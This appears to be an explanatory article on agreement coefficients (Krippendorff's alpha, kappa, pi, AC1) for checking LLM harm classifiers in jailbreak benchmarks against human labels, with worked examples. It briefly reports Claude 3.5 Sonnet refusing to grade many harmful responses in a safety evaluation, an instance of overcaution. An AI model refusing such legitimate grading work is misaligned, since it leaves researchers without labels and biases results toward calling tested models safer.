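# Krippendorff's alpha and related agreement coefficients for checking LLM harm classifiers against human raters

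## How safety benchmarks use an LLM to label harm, and what a human check can show

Krippendorff's alpha measures how closely two or more raters agree when they label the same items. It equals 1 when they agree on every item and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. A rater can be a person or a program. In AI safety research, it is often a large language model (LLM) that labels another model's output as harmful or harmless. Such a model is a harm classifier, which many papers call an LLM judge. Safety benchmarks depend on its labels, so researchers compare a sample of them with labels from people. They use alpha or related coefficients, such as Cohen's kappa, to measure the agreement.

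Alpha emerged in content analysis, as Krippendorff (2011) explains in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*. In that branch of social research, trained readers sort editorials, speeches or advertisements into categories so that analysts can count them. The counts are of little use if other readers would have sorted the texts differently. Many statistics already existed for testing this, and a 1988 review compared 43 of them for category labels alone. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, proposed alpha as the standard because it works with any number of raters, with categories or numerical scores, and with items that some raters skipped. Labelling model outputs for harm is much the same task, since each text gets one label according to written instructions and the labels are then counted.

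### One benchmark run

A run starts with a request that the tested model should refuse. *HELM Safety*, a collection of five safety benchmarks by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, gives the example of a user who asks how to make a bomb. A safe response declines, while an unsafe one starts listing the materials. The harm classifier receives the response, usually along with the request, and the classifier instructions, a prompt that explains what counts as harmful and how to answer. It then returns a label. After several hundred requests, the researchers divide the number of harmful labels by the number of responses to get the harmful rate, which is usually the benchmark's main result.

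Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write the procedure down exactly. They assembled 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them purely textual. An attack method turns each behaviour into test cases, which are prompts meant to get past the model's training to refuse (jailbreaks). The tested model then completes each prompt, up to 512 tokens (word fragments), always choosing the likeliest next token. Finally a classifier *c* returns 1 if the completion exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. For *N* test cases *x*₁ to *x*ₙ aimed at behaviour *y*, the attack success rate on model *f* is

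ASR = (1/*N*) Σ *c*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*)

This is the same as the harmful rate. The formula accounts for harm only through *c*, so errors in *c* directly affect the result.

Researchers must decide what *c* should count. Under the HarmBench criteria, a keylogger script with bugs in it counts because the model tried to write one, while a response that only discusses keyloggers does not. Mazeika and colleagues used the same criteria to label outputs by hand and to write the classifier's prompt, which is better practice than in much of the field. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the deliberate attempt to draw harmful output from a model. Of these, 35 used LLM judges, 39 used specified safety classifiers and only 13 used human annotation (many combined methods), while 23 gave no definition of harm. Such differences can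 affect how a single response is labelled. When a model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear, two classifiers flagged the story for violence and two others let it pass as parody.

Sometimes the classifier returns no label. Kaiyom and colleagues had several LLMs grade responses that DBRX-Instruct, an open model, had given to HarmBench requests. GPT-4o graded all of them, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded only 72.8%, mostly because it refused to grade the others. The refusals were concentrated among the more harmful responses, so dropping the ungraded items would make DBRX-Instruct look safer than it is.

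Developers run the same kind of pipeline on their own models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the complement, a safe completion rate, on prompts that the company chose for their difficulty and that do not represent ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for an earlier model, uses data much closer to ordinary traffic to estimate that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns would violate the harassment policy. It warns that automatic labels may be imprecise for behaviour this rare. Wan and colleagues tested an attack that disables a model's refusals, and their classifiers estimated its success rate at between 66% and 97%. A harm classifier may therefore have to work where harm is very rare, very common or anywhere in between.

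### The human check, and the trouble with percent agreement

Researchers usually check a classifier by having people label a small sample of responses, combining those labels into reference labels (often by majority vote) and counting how often the classifier matches. For *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), three experts labelled 100 conversations. All three agreed on 91, and the classifier matched the majority label on 98. Mazeika and colleagues report 93.2% agreement with human labels for their own classifier, compared with 88.4% for a GPT-4 prompt from earlier work and 69.9% for a method that looks for refusal phrases.

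All of these figures are percent agreement, the share of outputs to which two raters give the same label. Percent agreement is easy to compute, but it can be high even when a classifier detects no harm. If 5% of the outputs are harmful, a program that labels every output "harmless" agrees with the human labels on 95% of them, yet it reports a harmful rate of zero for every model tested. Whether 98 matches out of 100 is a good result therefore depends on how many of the 100 outputs were harmful. The same program would also get 98 matches if two were harmful, but only 50 if 50 were, in which case 98 matches would clearly show that the classifier had learned something.

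The same problem arises when both raters vary their labels. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give an example in which each rater uses one label for 95% of items and the other for 5%, regardless of content. By chance, they would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance. To correct for this, coefficients such as alpha rescale agreement so that the chance level is 0.

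Real classifiers fall into this trap. Wan and colleagues had 1,040 responses with human labels, 48 of them harmful, and compared eight automated evaluators on them. OpenAI's moderation service, a ready-made classifier, missed 35 of the 48 and flagged 45 harmless responses. Those two counts fix the whole table:

| | Human label: harmful | Human label: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier label: harmful | 13 | 45 | 58 |
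| Classifier label: harmless | 35 | 947 | 982 |
| Total | 48 | 992 | 1,040 |

Percent agreement is (13 + 947) / 1,040, or 92.3%. The program that always prints "harmless" would score 95.4%.

Four other quantities come out of the same table, and they are more informative:

- Prevalence is the share of outputs that are harmful according to the reference labels, here 48 / 1,040 = 4.6%.
- Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful outputs that the classifier labels harmful, here 13 / 48 = 27%.
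- Specificity is the share of truly harmless outputs that it labels harmless, here 947 / 992 = 95%.
- Precision is the share of outputs labelled harmful that truly are, here 13 / 58 = 22%.

"Truly" in these definitions means "according to the reference labels", which is a weaker thing.

The best of the eight was GPT-4o with instructions that state criteria and ask for a binary verdict. It made 9 misses and 8 false alarms, for 98.4% agreement. Its agreement is six percentage points higher than the other classifier's, but the gap is much larger on sensitivity (81% versus 27%) and precision (83% versus 22%). Cohen's kappa shows a similarly large gap, at .81 versus .21.

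The moderation service labelled 58 responses harmful (5.6%), while the human labels marked 48 as harmful (4.6%). The overall rates are close because the service's two kinds of error nearly cancelled. When Wan and colleagues split the responses by tested model, the errors no longer cancelled. The service's harmful rate was 3.5% for Llama-2 and 7.7% for Llama-3, compared with 4.2% and 5.0% from the human labels. A reader who saw only the service's rates would conclude that Llama-3 is twice as easy to attack as Llama-2.

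Mean absolute error, the average distance between the classifier's score and the human score, hides the same weakness. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) compares classifiers by this measure and notes that, when jailbreaks are rare, it favours a classifier that rarely reports them. On one dataset where 21% of responses were jailbreaks, a plain LLM judge came close to the best method on mean absolute error. Its F1, which combines precision and sensitivity into a score from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.58 down to 0.07 depending on the underlying model. The problem can appear even when harmful outputs are not very rare. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) includes a classifier with 85.5% agreement but 64.7% precision, so more than a third of the successful jailbreaks it reported were false.

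Sensitivity and specificity also show how developers choose to balance missed hazards against false alarms. The set of classifiers behind *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) misses 16.4% of hazardous responses and flags 37.9% of safe ones, so its sensitivity is about 84% and its specificity is about 62%. The benchmark's developers tuned it this way because they consider a missed hazard the worse error. They also caution against treating its absolute rates as precise.

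Published error rates do not always use these denominators. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) checked 270 responses against human labels and reported a "false negative rate" of 9.6% and a "false positive rate" of 3.7%, interpreting the first to mean that the classifier misses one violation in ten. The 26 misses and 10 false alarms give those percentages only when divided by all 270 responses. The reported precision of 94.4% implies about 170 correct harmful labels, and therefore roughly 196 harmful responses and 74 harmless ones. On the usual definitions, the classifier missed about 13% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless ones, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that the classifier is rarely too strict.

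### Stability, reproducibility and accuracy

High agreement can mean different things depending on whose labels are compared. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff separates three kinds of reliability. Stability is a rater's agreement with itself when it labels the same material again. Reproducibility (he also writes "replicability") is agreement between different raters who work independently from the same instructions. Accuracy is a rater's agreement with a trusted standard. He ranks reproducibility as stronger evidence than stability but weaker than accuracy.

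Running the harm classifier twice on the same outputs measures its stability. This test is easy to run, but passing it is weak evidence that the labels are correct, because a classifier with its randomness switched off tends to repeat its mistakes. Comparing one person's labels with another's measures the reproducibility of the human labels. For example, the two experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reached a kappa of 0.692.

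Most papers report how well the classifier agrees with reference labels, which measures accuracy only to the extent that those labels can be trusted as a standard. Krippendorff observes that trusted standards rarely exist, and that where one does, nobody needs to repeat the labelling except to test a small sample. Harm labels support his point. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers relabelled the 84 responses on which the classifier and the first human label disagreed, without seeing either verdict. The new human label matched the classifier's in 18 cases. Wan and colleagues' reference labels come from a single annotator, the first author, who could not always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. They present the labels as one explicit reference rather than as ground truth, so the kappa of .81 above measures agreement with one annotator.

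If the reference labels are themselves opinions, comparing them with the classifier's labels is a reproducibility test in which one of the raters is a machine. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two domain experts labelled 700 responses and agreed with each other on 93.4%. DeepSeek-v3 agreed with the first expert on 97.1% and with the second on 94.9%, so it was closer to each of them than they were to each other. This is good evidence that the model applies the criteria much as these two experts do, but it does not show which expert was right where they differed. Even full agreement would not show that the labels were correct because, as Artstein and Poesio point out, two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong.

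### Conditions on the data

Agreement is evidence that labels are reproducible only if the labels were produced under certain conditions. Hayes and Krippendorff set five for reliability data, and using a harm classifier can make each one hard to meet.

1. All raters follow common instructions. The people may work from a detailed guideline while the classifier gets a one-line request to rate harm from 1 to 5, and even a small rewording of that line can change its verdicts.
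2. Raters work independently of one another. The HarmBench classifier learned from data that GPT-4 had generated, so when it agrees with GPT-4 the second opinion is partly an echo of the first.
3. The units, here the model's outputs, are independent of one another. Benchmarks often aim many test cases at one behaviour, and a classifier that misreads one of the resulting near-identical responses will probably misread the rest.
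4. The units are a random sample, or nearly so, of the material in question. Researchers usually validate a harm classifier on a fixed test set and then run it on the output of new attacks, where *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit with 6,442 human-verified samples, found LLM judges on average only slightly better than a coin flip.
5. The raters are of a kind that others can find elsewhere. A commercial model can change without warning or disappear within a year, as Mazeika and colleagues note, and after that nobody can hire the same rater again.

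## Computing alpha and the related coefficients

Suppose one person and one harm classifier label the same 100 responses. Both flag 8 as harmful, the classifier alone flags 6 more, the person alone flags 2, and neither flags the other 84.

| | Human label: harmful | Human label: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier label: harmful | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Classifier label: harmless | 2 | 84 | 86 |
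| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Percent agreement is 92 / 100, or 0.92. From the same four counts, alpha is 0.623, Scott's pi is 0.621, Cohen's kappa is 0.623, prevalence-adjusted kappa is 0.84 and Gwet's AC1 is 0.899. A reader who saw only AC1 would think much better of the classifier than a reader who saw only alpha. The coefficients differ because the formulas attribute different amounts of the agreement to chance.

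### Alpha from the coincidence matrix

Alpha is 1 minus a ratio of two disagreements:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the disagreement the raters showed, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the labels were unrelated to the responses. Krippendorff calculates both from a coincidence matrix, a table that counts pairs of labels instead of responses.

To build the matrix, take each response in turn and enter its two labels as a pair, once in each order. A response that both raters call harmful adds 2 to the harmful–harmful cell. A disputed response adds 1 to the harmful–harmless cell and 1 to the harmless–harmful cell. The 100 responses carry 200 labels, so the entries sum to 200:

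| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Harmless | 8 | 168 | 176 |
| Total | 24 | 176 | 200 |

The totals are now counts of labels. There are 24 harmful labels, 14 from the classifier and 10 from the person. The matrix no longer shows who gave which label, and the 6 and the 2 from the original table are added together, so both off-diagonal cells contain 8.

Observed disagreement is the share of entries off the diagonal, (8 + 8) / 200 = 0.08. For expected disagreement, imagine all 200 labels in an urn. Draw one, keep it out, and draw another. The chance of a harmful label followed by a harmless one is 24/200 × 176/199, and the reverse order has the same chance, so

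*D*ₑ = 2 × 24 × 176 / (200 × 199) = 0.2123

and α = 1 − 0.08 / 0.2123 = 0.623. In other words, the two raters disagree about 38% as often as they would if someone had dealt out the labels at random.

With only two possible labels, the calculation fits on one line. Write *n* for the total number of labels, *n*₀ and *n*₁ for the numbers of harmless and harmful ones, and *o*₀₁ for the count in one of the two mismatching cells. Then

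α = 1 − (*n* − 1) × *o*₀₁ / (*n*₀ × *n*₁) = 1 − 199 × 8 / (176 × 24) = 0.623

The formula uses *n* − 1 because the first label drawn is not put back in the urn, and this matters mainly in small samples. In Krippendorff's smallest example, two observers agree on six of ten items and use a total of fourteen 0s and six 1s. Alpha is 1 − 19 × 4 / (14 × 6) = 0.095. If the first label were put back, the result would be 0.048, about half. In a sample of 200 labels, the same change only lowers the result from 0.623 to 0.621.

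### Five ways to define chance

Putting the first label back gives Scott's pi, which dates from 1955. Pi and the other coefficients usually appear in terms of agreement, as

(*A*ₒ − *A*ₑ) / (1 − *A*ₑ)

where *A*ₒ is percent agreement and *A*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved. Artstein and Poesio show that pi, kappa and an older coefficient called S share this formula and differ only in *A*ₑ. AC1 has the same form.

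Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of responses that the two raters label harmful (here 0.14 and 0.10), and let *p* be their average (0.12). The models of chance are then as follows.

| Coefficient | How labels would arise by chance | Expected agreement | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | Both raters draw from the pooled labels, without replacement | 1 − 0.2123 = 0.7877 | 0.623 |
| Scott's pi | Both raters draw from the pooled label frequencies | *p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.7888 | 0.621 |
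| Cohen's kappa | Each rater draws from their own label frequencies | *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) = 0.7880 | 0.623 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | Each label is equally likely | 1/2 | 0.84 |
| AC1 | Raters guess on some responses only | 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 0.2112 | 0.899 |

Prevalence-adjusted kappa is the simplest of these coefficients. It fixes chance agreement at one half, which reduces the formula to 2 × agreement − 1, so it contains the same information as percent agreement on a different scale. For two labels, it equals S and the G-index, which appear in older papers.

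With more than two labels, S takes chance agreement to be 1 divided by the number of labels on offer, so offering labels that nobody uses inflates S. If the instructions for the 100 responses had also offered the label "unclear" and neither rater had used it, chance agreement for S would drop to one third and S would rise from 0.84 to 0.88, although no rating had changed. AC1 would also rise, from 0.899 to 0.911. Alpha, pi and kappa would not change because they depend only on labels that somebody used. Hayes and Krippendorff include being unaffected by unused labels among their criteria for a good reliability measure.

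Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, bases AC1 on the premise that raters guess only when they do not know the answer. Raters then agree by chance only if at least one of them guesses and their labels happen to match. Gwet sets the probability of a match at one half because a guess could be either label. The probability that someone guessed is harder to determine because the data do not show which labels were guesses.

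Gwet approximates how often raters guess from how evenly the labels are spread. A rater who guessed every time would use both labels about equally, so a more even split suggests more guessing. His measure is the variance of the labels divided by the largest variance possible, which comes to 4*p*(1 − *p*). For the 100 responses this is 0.42, and half of that, 0.21, is the chance agreement in the table.

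The low share of harmful labels, 12%, therefore pushes pi and AC1 in opposite directions. In pi, most of the agreement is treated as chance, because two raters who rarely say "harmful" will often match by accident, whereas in AC1 the rarity of the label is treated as a sign that they were not guessing. With two labels, AC1's expected agreement (0.2112) is exactly 1 minus pi's (0.7888). When both raters split their labels evenly, all of these formulas put chance agreement at about one half, and the coefficients are nearly equal. They diverge as one label becomes dominant, which is why researchers still argue about which to trust when harm is rare.

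Gwet assumes in his model that every label a rater did not guess is correct, so all errors come from unlucky guesses. This fits harm classifiers badly because a classifier can be consistently wrong without guessing, for example by flagging every parody as violent.

### Pooled or separate label frequencies

Alpha and kappa both come to 0.623 for the 100 responses, but this is a coincidence. Both are slightly above pi, alpha because of its small-sample correction and kappa because the classifier flagged more responses than the person did.

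Keeping the 8 disagreements but changing which rater flagged each response isolates the effect of unequal flagging. If the classifier and the person each flag 4 responses that the other does not, pi and kappa are both 0.621. With the original split of 6 and 2, kappa is 0.623. If the classifier alone flags all 8, kappa is 0.627. Pi and alpha stay the same because the pooled labels are identical in all three cases.

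These differences are tiny, as they usually are when agreement is high. They can be large when a classifier flags far too much. Suppose the person finds 10 harmful responses out of 100, and the classifier flags those 10 and 40 others. Percent agreement is 0.60. The pooled labels include 60 harmful ones out of 200, so alpha and pi are both 0.05, while kappa is 0.20. Two-rater alpha approaches Scott's pi as the sample grows. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a recent guide to agreement measures, states that alpha for two raters with complete category labels is equivalent to Cohen's kappa, but this example shows that the two can differ substantially.

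Kappa can never be lower than pi. With two labels, pi's expected agreement exceeds kappa's by (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² / 2, which cannot be negative. Artstein and Poesio call this excess the annotator bias, *B*, and derive the resulting difference between the coefficients:

κ − π = *B* × (1 − *A*ₒ) / [(1 − *A*ₑ for κ) × (1 − *A*ₑ for π)]

For the over-flagging classifier, *B* is 0.4² / 2 = 0.08, and the formula gives 0.08 × 0.40 / (0.50 × 0.42) = 0.15, the difference between 0.20 and 0.05. The difference shrinks as agreement improves because the formula includes the factor 1 − *A*ₒ.

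Krippendorff regards this behaviour as a reason not to use kappa for reliability at all. He examined the mathematics of seven coefficients in *Reliability in Content Analysis* (2004), and his paper with Hayes gives a short version of the objection. A reliability test should show whether other raters would have produced the same data, so the raters have to be interchangeable. Kappa depends on which individuals took part, because its chance level is calculated from each rater's own habits. If one rater says "harmful" too often, the resulting systematic disagreement is evidence that the data are unreliable, yet kappa counts part of it as chance. At the same percent agreement, raters with similar habits get a lower kappa than raters with different habits.

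In *Evaluating Discourse and Dialogue Coding Schemes*, Craggs and Wood reach the same conclusion in a reply to Di Eugenio and Glass, who had recommended kappa because dialogue annotators often differ in how freely they use a label. Craggs and Wood see these differences as a reason not to use kappa. They argue that the test should predict how the labelling scheme will work for other annotators, and that the remedy for one annotator's habits is to recruit more annotators. They add that the row and column totals show differences in habits directly, so kappa isn't needed to detect them.

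Artstein and Poesio think the criticism that kappa rewards disagreement is overstated. It holds only if observed agreement stays fixed, and raters whose labelling habits differ also tend to agree less. They also think kappa is informative about whether the labels on which raters agree are right. For example, if an optimistic and a pessimistic stock analyst both recommend the same share, that recommendation deserves more confidence than one from two analysts who think alike. In their view, pi and alpha measure whether others could reproduce the labelling, and they too recommend pi or alpha for testing reliability.

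Human labels may also serve as the standard for a harm classifier instead of as a second opinion. Kappa then works as accuracy corrected for chance. Camporese, Massacci and Gong (2026) use it this way in *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments*, where four LLMs marked comments about vulnerable code for nine features, such as whether they mention a possible exploit. A useful feature applies to few comments, so chance agreement is high. Accuracy was over 75%, but correcting for chance cut it to about half that.

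This is a reasonable use of kappa, but it has a drawback for safety benchmarks. A classifier that labels items "harmful" more often than human raters do gets the harmful rate wrong, and alpha counts that difference in full. Anyone who prefers kappa should at least report the classifier's and the raters' harmful rates beside it.

### Several raters and missing labels

Fleiss's kappa covers studies with more than two raters. For each response, it computes the share of rater pairs that agree. If two of three raters say "harmful" and one says "harmless", one of the three pairs agrees, and the response scores 0.33. Observed agreement is the average of these scores, and expected agreement is calculated from the pooled label frequencies.

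Despite its name, Fleiss's kappa is a version of Scott's pi. For the 100 responses, it is 0.621. Artstein and Poesio trace much of the confusion in the literature to Fleiss's choice of name in 1971, and the "kappa" reported in computational linguistics papers is often his coefficient. Cohen's kappa can also be extended to several raters, keeping each rater's category frequencies separate instead of pooling them. The difference between the two methods shrinks as raters are added. In a study with 18 raters, Artstein and Poesio found that pooled and separate frequencies gave the same result to about three decimal places.

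Alpha allows the number of labels to vary between responses, while Fleiss's original formula requires the same number for every response. A response with *m* labels contains *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs, and each pair enters the coincidence matrix with a weight of 1/(*m* − 1). The response therefore contributes *m* to the total, one for each label. Without the weight, a response with four labels would contribute 12 and a response with two labels only 2. A response with a single label contains no pairs, so it is excluded from the calculation.

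Krippendorff illustrates this with four observers who sort 12 items into categories 1 to 5. Seven of the 48 possible labels are missing, and one item has only a single label, which leaves 40 labels that can form pairs. The observers disagree on three items, each with a full set of four labels:

- Item 2 has three 2s and a 3. Of its 12 ordered pairs, 6 match and 6 do not. With a weight of 1/3, it adds 2 to the matches and 2 to the mismatches.
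- Item 8 has three 1s and a 2, and adds the same amounts.
- Item 6 has a 1, a 2, a 3 and a 4. None of its 12 pairs match, so it adds 4 to the mismatches.

Observed disagreement is therefore 8 / 40 = 0.20. The 40 labels consist of nine 1s, thirteen 2s, ten 3s, five 4s and three 5s. Two labels drawn from them at random differ 77.9% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.20 / 0.779 = 0.743.

Gwet (2015), in *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*, calculated other coefficients for the same data, using versions that allow for missing labels. Fleiss's kappa was 0.761 and AC1 was 0.775. The raters used the five categories fairly evenly, so the coefficients' estimates of chance agreement differ much less here than for the 100 responses. Alpha is lowest partly because it gives more weight to items with more labels. Agreement is 0.818 when all items count equally, but 0.80 when they are weighted by their number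 of labels, because all three disputed items have four labels.

A single item can change alpha substantially in a dataset this small. In *krippendorffsalpha*, a paper describing R software, Hughes (2021) removed item 6, and alpha rose from 0.743 to 0.857.

Alpha's tolerance of gaps can also mislead. Return to the 100 responses and suppose that a second person labels only the 8 disputed ones, calling 4 harmful and 4 harmless. Each now has two labels that match and one that does not, and after weighting it adds exactly one mismatch in each order, as it did before. But the matrix has gained 8 labels on its diagonal, and alpha rises to

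1 − 207 × 8 / (180 × 28) = 0.671

The classifier and the first person still disagree about all 8 responses. Extra labels should therefore go to all the responses or to a random subset of them.

Labels that are not missing at random cause a similar problem. If the only raters are one person and the Claude 3.5 Sonnet grader described earlier, alpha omits every response that the grader refused to grade, and those tended to be the more harmful ones. The result therefore applies only to the responses that the grader graded.

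When three people and one classifier go into the same alpha calculation, only three of the six pairs of raters include the classifier. Half of the evidence in the combined alpha is therefore about how well the people agree with one another. Assessing the classifier requires calculating its agreement with the people separately.

### Severity scales

Many classifiers score harm from 1 to 5 instead of giving a yes or no. The calculations so far would treat a disagreement between 1 and 5 as no worse than one between 4 and 5. Alpha can distinguish them by weighting each pair of labels by a squared distance between the two labels, in both the observed and the expected disagreement.

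For ordinal data, where the order of the scores is meaningful but the size of the steps may not be, Krippendorff measures the distance between two scores by counting all the labels from the lower score through the higher one and subtracting half the labels at those two scores. In the four-observer data, the distance from 1 to 3 is (9 + 13 + 10) − (9 + 10) / 2 = 22.5, and the distance from 3 to 4 is (10 + 5) − (10 + 5) / 2 = 7.5. Alpha uses the squared distance, so a disagreement between 1 and 3 counts nine times as much as one between 3 and 4. Ordinal alpha is 0.815, compared with 0.743 when the categories are treated as unordered. If the steps are equal and the distance is the difference between the scores (interval data), alpha is 0.849.

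The increase can be much larger. Hayes and Krippendorff had five observers rate 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale of how likely a political challenger seemed to win. Ordinal alpha was 0.76, but treating the scores as unordered categories gave 0.48. Most of the disagreements were only one step apart, so the observers agreed fairly well on the order of the articles but much less well on the exact scores.

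Harm scores can produce odd ordinal distances when most outputs get a 1. If 200 labels include 160 1s and 10 each of 2s, 3s, 4s and 5s, the distance from 1 to 2 is 85, while the distance from 2 to 5 is only 30. Alpha squares these distances, so a disagreement between 1 and 2 counts about eight times as much as one between 2 and 5. That may be acceptable if 1 means harmless and all higher scores mean some harm, but it is hard to defend if 2 means "trivial" and 5 means "dangerous". In his paper on alpha, Gwet criticises these distances because they depend on the sample and lack a simple interpretation. His alternative depends only on the scale. On a five-point scale, it deducts a tenth of full agreement for a difference of one step, three tenths for two steps, six tenths for three and all of it for four.

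In software, "ordinal alpha" does not always mean Krippendorff's version. Hughes lists the ordinal distance as the squared difference between ranks, with equal steps, which would give 0.849 instead of 0.815 on the four-observer data. A paper that reports ordinal alpha should include the distance function used.

Some benchmarks collect scores from 1 to 5 but count only a 4 or a 5 as harmful. Ordinal alpha is the wrong measure for these benchmarks because it treats a 3 and a 4 as neighboring scores, even though only the 4 counts as harmful. It also treats a 1 and a 3 as a disagreement, even though both count as harmless. Converting the scores to harmful or harmless before applying the binary formula measures agreement on the categories the benchmark uses.

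The range of the scale can affect agreement. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked twelve graduate students and six LLMs to score the same 150 items on three scales: 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The raters could use fractions on all three, so even the shortest scale allowed fine distinctions. They measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is closely related to interval alpha and also equals 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement between the average human score and the average LLM score was 0.853 on 0–5, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. Within each group, the raters were highly consistent on every scale.

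The items came from six benchmarks, 25 from each. The closest to harm classification is ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements for testing hate speech detection. Its figures were 0.862, 0.832 and 0.834, which are too close to rank from 25 items. On MT-Bench, which tests the quality of chatbot answers, the 0–10 scale did best. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the choice of scale matters than that 0–5 is always best. Its main figures also describe the average of six models, while a benchmark often relies on one. On the 0–5 scale, the best single model, GPT-4o, reached 0.816, and the weakest, a small Mistral model, reached 0.596.

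The same study shows why a coefficient of this kind is a poor measure of the size of the errors. On the 0–5 scale, human and LLM averages were closer for MT-Bench (a difference of 8.5% of the range) than for ToxiGen (13%), yet agreement was lower for MT-Bench (0.517) than for ToxiGen (0.862). Like alpha, an intraclass correlation compares disagreement about each item with the spread of scores across items. If all the items should get similar scores, even small errors are large relative to that spread.

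### Which coefficient fits which data

James sorts agreement measures by the type of data, the number of raters and whether labels are missing. The choices below follow from applying those criteria to harm labels and considering the arguments about pooling.

| Data | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Harmful or harmless, two raters, no gaps | Alpha or Scott's pi. Cohen's kappa is an option if the human labels serve as a fixed standard, with both harmful rates beside it. |
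| Harmful or harmless, several raters, equal numbers of labels | Alpha or Fleiss's kappa, which are nearly the same in large samples |
| Any number of raters, some labels missing | Alpha, after checking why the labels are missing |
| Severity scores from 1 to 5 | Ordinal alpha with a stated distance function, or binary alpha if the benchmark applies a cut-off |
| Numerical scores, such as 0–100 | Interval alpha or an intraclass correlation for absolute agreement |
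| One label far more common than the other | Alpha, with sensitivity and specificity. AC1 and prevalence-adjusted kappa can accompany it but should not replace it. |

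## Designing the comparison with human raters

Researchers who check a harm classifier against human raters have to decide which outputs the raters will label, how many raters will label each one, and what instructions they will follow. They also have to decide whether to compare the classifier with each rater or with the majority label. Published claims that a classifier matches or outperforms human raters often depend on that last decision.

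### Which outputs to label

The sample should come from the outputs the benchmark reports on, covering the same tested models, attacks and languages, because classifiers make more errors on some kinds of output than on others. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), LLM evaluators agreed with human raters 62% to 71% of the time overall. All of them fell below 60% on self-harm, while the best reached 78% on child sexual abuse material. A simple random sample of 100 outputs from a benchmark with ten equally common kinds of harm would include about ten of each, which is too few to reveal a gap like this.

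Stratified sampling sets in advance how many outputs to draw from each group. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark in South Asian languages, people labelled 3,000 outputs, 5% of the total, balanced across harm categories, languages and tested models. Balancing changes the mix of outputs, so an overall coefficient describes agreement on the researchers' chosen mix rather than the benchmark's own. Researchers can report each group separately or weight the groups by their shares in the benchmark. The problem is worse when researchers deliberately add harmful outputs to the sample.

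Near-identical requests make a sample less informative than its size suggests. *Eudaimonia* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses real user messages to build a benchmark of harmful social behaviour by chatbots, such as flattery or posing as a human. Merging duplicates and dropping messages that were too similar in meaning cut the 1,047 candidates to 368.

The number of outputs to label depends on the smallest difference the study has to detect. If a classifier agrees with the reference labels on 90 of 100 outputs, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 83% to 95%. A sample of 100 can therefore rule out a very poor classifier, but it cannot distinguish 88% agreement from 92%. A claim about one category needs a sample of the same size from that category.

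### How many people, and which people

With one human label per output, researchers can measure how often the classifier agrees with a person, but not how often people agree with one another. A kappa of 0.65 is then hard to interpret, because the classifier may be poor or people may disagree on the question. A second label lets researchers measure agreement between people and use it as a baseline. A third makes a majority vote possible and allows the statistical tests described below.

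Different people can label different outputs. Huang and colleagues divided 90 responses into three groups of 30 and gave each group to a different pair of raters, so each of the six raters labelled only 30 responses. Once each output has three labels, it is usually better to spend the remaining budget on labelling more outputs. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) simulated a procedure for deciding whether an LLM can replace a human rater and found that panels of three used the labels most efficiently. Larger panels helped only modestly, while going from 100 to 200 items raised the share of good LLMs that passed from 88% to 98%.

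Raters should label separately before discussing their labels. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had 17 pairs of students rank responses by harm, but each pair submitted one agreed ranking, so nobody could calculate how well the students agreed. Two of the researchers had to relabel 85 prompts, five from each pair, to check the students' work. On a ranking similarity score from 0 to 1, their rankings scored 0.66 against the students' rankings and at most 0.57 against those of any of three large LLMs.

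In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026), two people separately labelled chatbot responses to users with symptoms of psychosis. They reached a kappa of 0.80 before they discussed their disagreements and settled on reference labels.

The choice of raters also affects how far the result generalises. Reese and colleagues' raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training. Huang and colleagues' raters belonged to the research group that built the benchmark, and people who work together may agree more than strangers who have only the written instructions.

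### The same instructions for people and classifier

If human raters and the classifier follow different rules, their disagreements come partly from errors and partly from differences between the rules. The human guidelines for *IndicSafe* mirrored the classifier's prompt, with definitions and examples of all four labels. In a second study of 180 responses, Huang and colleagues gave their raters the rubric text from the classifier's instructions.

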